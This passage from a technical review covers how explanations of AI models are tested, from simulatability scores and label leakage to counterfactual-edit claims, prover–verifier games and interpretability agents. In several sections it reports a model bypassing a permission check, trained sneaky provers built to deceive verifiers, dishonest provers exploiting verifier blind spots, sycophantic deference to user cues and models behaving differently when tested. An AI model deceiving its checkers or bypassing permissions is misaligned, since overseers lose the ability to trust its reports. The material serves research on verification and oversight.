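Antonello and colleagues tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of the 51 voxels, 41 were more active during their own paragraph, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. For most voxels, the researchers estimated that even an ideal paragraph would raise activity by only 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, so the descriptions achieved between a quarter and a half of the possible increase.

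The researchers also worked out why some descriptions failed. The paragraphs matched their descriptions, and most of the formulas predicted a strong response to them. The failures therefore came mainly from formulas that were described fairly accurately but modeled the brain poorly. The researchers had an easy way to spot some likely failures in advance. They had built two formulas for each voxel from two different language models, and descriptions were more likely to succeed in the scanner when the two formulas agreed on which phrases mattered.

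They then tested whole regions, including three that all respond to places. Stories written from the original description of one region also activated the others, so the researchers looked for descriptions that would activate one region without activating the other two. This worked for two of the three. Place names activated one region more than its neighbours, and "unappetizing foods" did so for another. The description for the third, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026) reports that the method "teased the three apart", which overstates the paper's result.

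Antonello and colleagues also searched for stories that would activate just one of five regions in the brain's language network, and found none. They treat this as strong support for the theory that the five regions do the same job. As with the search for a rival program, a failed search is good evidence only if it would have found a difference that existed. The same method had already failed to isolate one of the place regions, so it might have missed a difference here too.

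The method was less consistent when the researchers used it to look for unknown regions. In two of the participants, they divided the front part of the brain into hundreds of small patches and kept those with the most stable descriptions. In one person, 47 of 73 patches responded as predicted, and in the other, 21 of 128 did. Some of the successful patches, including those that responded to dialogue, clock times and measurements, were in similar places in both people.

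A successful prediction can also fit more than one description. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is devoted to birthdays and think the voxel more likely responds to social gatherings in general. Both descriptions predict more activity during a story about a birthday party. A story about a wedding or a dinner with friends would help decide between them.

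## Can prediction scores be trusted?

A prediction score is good evidence about an explanation if the observer would have predicted less accurately without the explanation and if the test cases resemble the ones the checker cares about. Many published scores do not meet one of these conditions. Language models that stand in for human readers often predict correctly without using the explanation, and some explanations raise the score by revealing an answer instead of describing the target. Training models to score well has also produced large gains on one kind of case and almost none on another.

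### Observers that solve the task themselves

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an observer is given an explanation and has to predict the classifier's outputs. An observer that judges each review correctly will match the classifier whenever the classifier is right, regardless of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues tested how much simulator models, which take the observer's role, rely on this shortcut.

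The target models were small classifiers that sorted texts into classes, such as biographies by profession or online comments by emotion. The simulator model was given the names of the classes and, in most versions of the test, 20 texts with the classifier's labels. Some versions added an explanation, which could be a list of concepts the classifier associates with each class, the words that most influenced each label, or a written rationale. The simulator then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts.

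The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. An observer that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5 on average. Simulators given the class names but no examples or explanation scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Matching the classifier on every text it got right contributes at most 0.5, so a simulator that scores 0.7 must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably both misclassify the same ambiguous texts. On these datasets, a simulator that scored 0.7 with an explanation would have done no better than one without it.

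Explanations changed the scores very little. For three of the four simulators, lists of concepts raised the average by about one to three points out of 100, and the other explanations mostly helped less. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. Explanations with different content could also score the same. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both averaged 0.712, although one linked "dentist" to terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" and the other reported only that words like "Professor" counted against it. On film reviews, simulators that saw only the class names gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time, and so matched the classifier on only about half the texts. Telling simulators to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

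Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulator could not easily solve the task alone. They do not conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations. The simulators were small models that answered without reasoning first. A stronger model might use an explanation better, but it would also solve the task better without one.

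The paper recommends testing on more of the target's mistakes, and on tasks too new or difficult for the simulator to solve from prior knowledge. It also recommends using several simulators and reporting the results for each. These steps make the explanation's own contribution easier to see.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Another way to block the shortcut is to hide the class names. If the classes are labeled Class_0 and Class_1, the simulator has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class behind each label, such as "surgeon" for Class_0.

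On average, the empty explanation scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method. When the class names were visible, it changed the score by only 0.002, so it helped only by decoding the labels. Banning class names from explanations would not solve the problem, because a synonym reveals just as much. The researchers suggest including an explanation like this in every test with hidden class names, because a real method that cannot beat it may also get its score from decoding the labels.

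This problem, known as label leakage, is older than today's models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme form, in which a helper and an observer are trained together and develop a code. The helper writes a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one, and the observer predicts perfectly from explanations that contain no reasons.

Hase and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020. They first check whether the observer can predict the target's answer from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation leaks. They then measure how much explanations help in the leaking and non-leaking cases separately, and average the two results with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten raise it by 2. The ordinary average gain is about 27 points, and the adjusted one is 16. *Evaluating Explanations* objects that it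 is unclear how averaging solves the problem. In this example, 15 of the 16 points still come from the leaking cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* instead trains a student model to imitate the target using examples with explanations, then has it predict the target's answers to new questions without them. Because the student sees no explanations during the test, they can't give away the answers in code, and the student can benefit only from what it learned about the target.

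Asking the observer about a changed question prevents only the simplest leaks, because the explanation can still contain facts that settle the new question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small open-weight models a passage and a question, then had GPT-5-mini predict the models' answers to a different question about the same passage. Showing GPT-5-mini the step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points. Showing it the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised the share by 10 to 17 points, and short justifications written afterwards raised it by 3 to 4. The most influential single words made almost no difference.

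In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question asked when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890, but after reading the reasoning, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning helped by stating a fact about the passage that any careful reader could have found.

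Hong and Roth measured how common this is by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in predicting the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore did not depend on whose reasoning it was. They also ran the student test, and step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped there too. The quoted sentences had done well when GPT-5-mini could read them during the test, but they did not reliably help a student.

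### What a tool adds to reading the transcript

In all these tests, researchers decided in advance which question to change and how. Karvonen and colleagues wanted cases whose causes nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), is the one that found the randomNum mistake. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
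2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. Behaviours go forward if they score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the answers. Claude also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. The target gives 30 new answers to each edited prompt, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer. A thorough investigation includes about 10 to 15 such experiments.
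4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The researchers average five such scores and keep the investigation if the result is at least 8.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured experiments as ground truth, because even among the surviving explanations, many probably miss a cause or get one partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard claims that fall in between.

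With 30 answers to each version, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 points, so the gap between the cutoffs for true and false claims excludes most claims that might change from true to false if someone repeated the experiment. The 44-point drop for randomNum when the prompt asked for bugs falls in this gap, so it can't be used as a true or a false claim. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the agent selected for testing.

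The researchers used the claims to test three tools that read a target model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in English, and a sparse autoencoder lists the labelled features that are active. An AI agent read the transcript (the prompt and the target's answer) and estimated the probability that a claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool.

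The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each number is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
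| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini perform worse. The tools also did not help with a second target, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the agent's instructions and settings.

The agents did take the tools into account. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. An agent estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma had registered MiniLM's limitation, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%.

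In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent decided that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it eliminated the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the successes and failures cancelled out because the tools usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but hardly ever connected them. When the researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they found the cause stated explicitly for three (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of these true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and added almost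 nothing to what the agent could work out from the transcript.

The tools could still be useful despite this finding. They matter most when no clean test exists, and anyone who can run the target could test these claims directly. The agents could also only read the activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Earlier studies found the same kinds of tools helpful for models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In their own cases, the cause was already in the prompt, among many other things.

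In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers called the test fair but said it did not cover the strongest case for the tools, which is answering questions such as whether a model avoided harm only because it recognised that it was being tested. The same researcher had still thought the tools might help, because some causes are hard to guess from a transcript. For instance, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. In its reasoning, Qwen called the show a big hit, but when the researchers moved it to the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

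Anthropic uses these tools in its safety reports for new models. According to one report, a model had viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a prediction about a counterfactual. They advise treating such claims as no more than "suggestive evidence" when only the tools support them. They add that most of these case studies omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool added.

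The tools may be less useful as a source of ideas than their published successes suggest. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the original work on natural-language autoencoders to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, the models included the cause that the autoencoder had revealed in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

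### Training a model on its score

Once developers can score explanations, they can train a model to score well. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes such training, gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If this is accurate, an observer can predict every refusal. The policy is bad, but the explanation is still useful because it shows where the model will refuse too much or too little. The example also suggests a risk that training will raise a model's score by simplifying its behavior without improving its explanations.

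In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning from which a simulator could predict the answer to a changed question. In one setting, they planted a cue in the original question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and removed it from the changed one. The simulator had to infer from the reasoning whether the cue had decided the answer. When the simulator was wrong, the model made up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator got it right. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

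In one question, a woman asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and an added line had the user suggest that it was not. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the suggestion in its reasoning but gave other grounds for agreeing with it. After training, it still deferred to the user, as the training allowed, but wrote that it would normally say yes and would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion.

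Hase and Potts scored this setting by combining the share of influenced answers the simulator caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. A simulator that never reported influence would score zero. Training improved the score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the share of influenced answers the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

The other setting used ordinary questions that a language model had altered, for example by replacing "most" with "least". Here the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become more consistent, and the reasoning was no more informative than before. Training in one setting did not help in the other.

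The 35 and the 2 differ partly because they are on different scales. If cues decide 35% of answers, catching 87% of those cases instead of 12% adds about 26 points of accuracy, which is still far more than 2. When a cue is planted, the model can learn to report that one likely influence, but an ordinary question has no such obvious candidate.

Karvonen and colleagues trained on a much wider range of causes. They showed a model its own transcript and one of CHIVE's claims, and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims, and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 that it had produced by investigating itself. Both became much better at judging new claims, including those from simulated conversations unlike the training data. They also improved on planted cues, which the training had not targeted.

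The improvement has limits. After training, both models judged claims about themselves about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so Qwen's skill probably did not come from special access to its own workings. The yes-or-no answers were also less reliable than the overall scores suggest. On exam questions with planted cues, the larger Qwen model recognised only 45% of the cases where the cue had mattered, up from 19%. The smaller one still reported an influence in 53% of cases where there was none.

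A checker usually wants to ask open questions, such as why the model did something. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write out the causes CHIVE had found, with the supporting experiments. They gave these explanations to five simulator models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the explanations made no difference. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but hurt the strongest, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

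For example, if observers who believe an explanation predict correctly 65% of the time, believing it helps an observer who would otherwise be right 55% of the time and hurts one who would otherwise be right 75% of the time. A developer who tested only with the weaker observer would conclude that the training had worked.

Training can also change the behaviour that the explanations describe. Suppose a model's answer depends on a hint, and developers train it to say so. If the training also makes the model give the same answer with or without the hint, the explanation it learned is false. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that trained explanations match the new behaviour, even though the training examples describe the original. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by penalising Qwen3-8B for any change in its ordinary answers. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, so the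 training examples remained accurate, but its predictions did not improve.

### Who chooses the cases

If an explanation predicts 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, a checker can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such cases, because an explanation that failed on 1% would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation doesn't apply to cases chosen another way, and none of the tests above used a random sample of everything the target might do.

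CHIVE investigates only behaviours that another model flags as surprising and that occur fairly often. Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with vague causes, with edits that changed several things at once, or with results they could not reproduce. This cut the claims about Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294. When all the claims were restored, the tools still did not help, but the two trained Qwen models, which had equalled Opus on the filtered claims, did slightly better than Opus. Most of their advantage came from the claims with vague causes. The filters were reasonable, but they affected which predictor did best.

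Hase and Potts instead kept an ordinary question only if the simulator and the target disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by solving the task. This guards against the shortcut that Poché and colleagues found, but the accuracy figures therefore describe unusually difficult cases. A checker who wants to know how often an explanation will mislead people in everyday use also needs typical cases.

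The helper should not choose the cases or be able to guess how the checker will choose them. Even a small change from the expected kind of case can affect the score. When Hase and Potts planted cues that recommended an answer, training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72%. When the cues warned against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. A checker who tested only recommendations would have missed the much smaller gain on warnings.

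## What does a separate verifier add?

A separate verifier takes the decision to accept a claim away from the system that made it. This helps when the verifier catches mistakes that the other system missed or concealed, but much less when both have the same weaknesses. The best results so far come from mathematics problems with known answers, and explanations of AI models seldom have a known answer to check against.

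### Why a verifier needs both completeness and soundness

A verifier can be complete or sound and still be useless. One that accepts everything is complete, because it accepts every correct claim, and one that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a false one. Acceptance is informative only if the verifier would probably have rejected a false claim, and rejection is informative only if it would probably have accepted a true one.

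The two properties conflict, because more checks catch more faults but also give the helper more chances to make a mistake that gets a correct answer rejected. In the conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as their example, suppose that one of the 50 requirements is broken and the organiser checks requirements at random. Each check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the fault, so the organiser needs 149 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5% (0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 4.9%). Now suppose the schedule is correct, but the helper cites the wrong record in 2% of its answers, which also fails the check. The chance that the schedule passes all 149 checks is again 4.9%. The organiser would reject nearly every schedule, good or bad, and would do better to check each of the 50 requirements once.

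A check that catches false claims more often can fix this, but running more checks cannot. Zhang and colleagues mention one such check, Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication. To test the claim that A times B equals C, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies both sides by it and compares the results. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. A wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row. With the same 2% rate of bad answers, a correct product would pass all five about 90% of the time.

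### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

There is no equivalent of Freivalds' test for matrix products that works on arguments in English, so Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to do the verifying. They had found that rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems raised its accuracy but made its solutions longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

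Their remedy was a prover–verifier game, in which "prover" is another word for the proposer. A large model plays the prover in two roles, which its prompt assigns. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that do. The verifier is a much smaller model. Each round of training has two phases:

1. *Train the verifier.* A fresh copy of the small model learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
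2. *Train the prover.* The prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one of its roles, and the verifier scores them. A solution that scores below the batch average earns −1. A solution that scores above it earns its margin over the average if it fits the role, and loses the same amount if it does not.

Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above average. If it is correct, the helpful prover gains 0.8 and the sneaky prover loses 0.8. If it is incorrect, the gain and loss are swapped. The researchers know the right answers, so they never reward a prover just for convincing the verifier.

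In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers up to 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover's only error was to write that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25. It then rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each should pay $100.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, and after the first round, none managed within the training budget to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers a tenth of that size could still be fooled for several more rounds.

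The training also made solutions easier for people to judge, although it used no human judgements. Across nearly 16,000 judgements, 75 contractors were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct.

This result covers only honest mistakes, because the main study left out the sneaky prover's solutions. Only ten contractors judged those solutions, in an earlier pilot, and their accuracy fell as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy. Still, the game seems to have made honest solutions easier for people to judge and deliberate deceptions harder. Unlike the contractors, the verifier got new training against each generation of deceptions.

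The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers, about 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee. This difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to write answers that are easy to check. The exact figures are mainly of historical interest because current models solve nearly all such problems.

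### Writing the proof after the answer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was avoidable. They had asked one model both to find the answer and to present it clearly, and they suggested giving the second job to another model. Kim and Lee tried this. They also dropped Kirchner and colleagues' requirement that the helpful prover be correct every time. Their definition of completeness requires only that the verifier accept correct answers.

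In their version, a solver first learns only to get answers right, and then its training stops. An honest translator rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one. If the solver is wrong, the honest translator must defend a wrong answer too, and the verifier should reject it.

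On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with its translator, while a prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. Adding the translator lost almost no accuracy, but this was close to inevitable because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human study. They report only that the text became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

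The 22.3% probably exaggerates how much the ordinary game hurts performance. The drop from 57% to 22% is much steeper than the drop from 80% to 60% that Kirchner and colleagues found, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be because their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They also used small, old models, with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

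Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, whatever reasoning it uses. That is enough for someone who only needs the answer, but it doesn't show how the solver reached it. A different model writes the justification afterwards, much as DeepSeek V3 did for R1's answers in Palod and colleagues' study.

### Verifiers written by hand

A trained verifier may have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by using a short program that people write and prove sound. In their example, a student's language model answers an algebra question with "42". The model gets 90% of such questions right, but the student can't tell from this average whether 42 is correct. A self-proving model gives its answer and then has to prove it correct to the program, which may send it further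 queries.

Amit and colleagues trained a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and give a short proof of its answer. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the network can supply the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the network claimed 3 instead, it could not supply a valid pair, because any sum of whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

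In Amit and colleagues' method, soundness holds for every question and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. Kirchner and colleagues require only that the verifier resist sneaky provers of the same kind as the helpful one, so a stronger model could still fool it. Amit and colleagues cannot guarantee that the model will prove any particular correct answer, because its success rate is an average over questions. If a model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, then at least 89% of the model's answers are correct.

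There are two proposed ways to train a model to prove its answers to a verifier. The model can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can try its own proofs and receive a reward whenever the verifier accepts one. If the verifier were itself a trained model, the second method would teach the model to exploit the verifier's mistakes. A sound verifier leaves almost no mistakes to exploit because it hardly ever accepts a proof of a wrong answer.

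To build a verifier by hand, somebody must define exactly what makes an answer correct and find a way to check answers that takes less work than solving the problem. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models depend on hand-made verifiers, and uses learned ones instead.

A few claims about AI models do have a verifier of this kind. People can write down in advance the procedure for testing the randomNum claim, and no argument from the helper can influence it. But the procedure tests only the prediction that renaming the parameters lowers the error rate, and no program can check directly that Gemma "relied on the names".

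### A helper that designs its own tests

Researchers usually have to design a new experiment to test each claim about a model's internals. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this work to an AI agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). HyVE studied circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. The researchers told it which components belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what those components did.

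Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings they already knew. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, with 163 components in all. One of these networks reads a list of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE analysed one of its layers as follows:

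1. *Observe.* The layer's output for "x" was very different from its output for other letters, which were all much alike.
2. *Hypothesise.* HyVE proposed that the layer detects whether a letter is "x".
3. *Test.* HyVE wrote code to replace the layer's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and the reverse. The network's answers changed almost exactly as if the letters themselves had changed.
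4. *Decide.* HyVE accepted the hypothesis. Had the result contradicted it, HyVE would have proposed another, up to a limit of three.

The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Each model had to choose one of five labels for every component, describe the component's role, and identify the task the whole circuit performs.

| Language model | Components labelled correctly | Circuits whose task it identified | Code runs without an error |
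|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The labelling scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the labels apply only to attention heads and the other three only to the layers between them, so always choosing the most common label for each type of component would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%. The task scores are more impressive, because HyVE had to describe each task in its own words and two judge models both had to accept the description.

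The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, and most failures came later. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs ended in an error. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were weaker.

A test can also run without errors but provide little evidence for an explanation. In one network that flags words typical of spam, a layer examines each word separately. An agent proposed that this layer combined information from earlier words. It then replaced some of the layer's activations, switched off a neuron and predicted that performance would drop. That prediction would hold if the layer did anything useful, whether or not it combined information from earlier words.

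When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Testing therefore corrects some wrong explanations, if the model can design good tests and write code that runs. Code errors seem more likely than poor test design to become rarer as models improve.

The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running the same Claude model with no set procedure. It identified the tasks as often as HyVE did (77%), but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. A reader couldn't tell from the final scores alone which explanations it had tested and which it had guessed.

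Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a circuit from an ordinary language model, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight of them correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks in the main experiment, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanies the answer for a cause of it. Success on purpose-built networks may therefore not carry over to ordinary language models, though this test covered only one circuit.

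### Agreement that came partly from memory

Khan and colleagues used purpose-built networks partly because of a problem with well-known circuits. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a similar agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those human experts had published in six earlier analyses. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each explanation to a published one. The agent did fairly well, and so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments.

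The best-known of these circuits helps GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers simply asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the attention heads by number and described each one's role. GPT-5 also recalled the published findings. The proposer, the judge and the answer key could therefore agree because all three drew on the same paper. Anyone reading the agent's transcripts would probably have missed this, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms.

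Haklay and colleagues then tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. If Claude had relied only on memory, this would not have affected its accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed until the mixture was about 70% noise, then fell sharply, so Claude did use the results. Below that level, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the patterns may have remained visible through the noise.

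Published explanations can also be wrong. Experts had described one head in another model as attending to the previous token. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so an agent that sorts heads by function should put interchangeable heads in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18 across five tasks, the experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. The test scores only the grouping, so an agent that sorted every head correctly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that also got the descriptions right.

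### What makes a verifier independent

HyVE is only partly a proposer–verifier pair, because the same language model proposes the hypothesis, designs the test, writes the code and interprets the result. Only the target's response is outside its control. This is a real constraint, but as the spam example shows, a proposer can choose a test that almost any hypothesis would pass, even without intending to deceive. A second system that chose the test, or that had to name a rival hypothesis the test would rule out, would make this harder.

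When the verifier judges arguments instead of running experiments, nothing outside the two models constrains the verdict, so the differences between them matter more. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds of training. They suspect that the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of such a similar verifier, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

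*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested pairs of existing models without any training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into three to five smaller claims. The verifier challenges the weakest claim and eventually accepts or rejects the answer. The table compares the answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed with all the others. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test that covers many subjects.

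| Prover | Verifier | Questions | Correct when accepted unchanged | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Itself, in the same response | GPQA Diamond | 84% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 59% | 31% |

When Sonnet verified its own answers, the gap between accepted and other answers was 14 points, compared with 29 when the smaller Haiku was the verifier. Sonnet accepted all its own answers until the researchers required it to raise at least one challenge. Part of the difference may come from Sonnet having to fit the whole exchange into one response, which the separate pair did not have to do.

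Using a different model as the verifier is not enough if that model lacks the knowledge to find the errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than the rest, so a checker would have done better to reverse its verdicts. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate.

A simpler method did about as well on GPQA Diamond. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and trusted only unanimous answers, which were right 91.5% of the time and covered 72% of the questions. The answers Haiku accepted covered 65%. The separate verifier added the ability to catch mistakes that Sonnet makes consistently. Haiku's procedure rejected eight of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong, but it also rejected 27 that were right.

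All of this assumes that the prover defends the answer it considers best. A verifier that is accurate on average offers little protection against a dishonest prover, which can look for the cases where the verifier fails. Model judges have known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a model's verdict as evidence only if there is a limit on how often the model accepts false claims, whatever the prover does.

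The prover can also steer a conversation towards its strongest points. Zhang and colleagues address this by including some checks that the prover cannot influence. Suppose the verifier flips a coin in each round, runs Freivalds' test on heads, and asks about anything suspicious on tails. A wrong matrix product then fails each round with probability at least 1/4, even if the follow-up questions catch nothing. This still depends on someone carrying out the checks correctly, and human verifiers make mistakes and get tired.

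### Training on known answers

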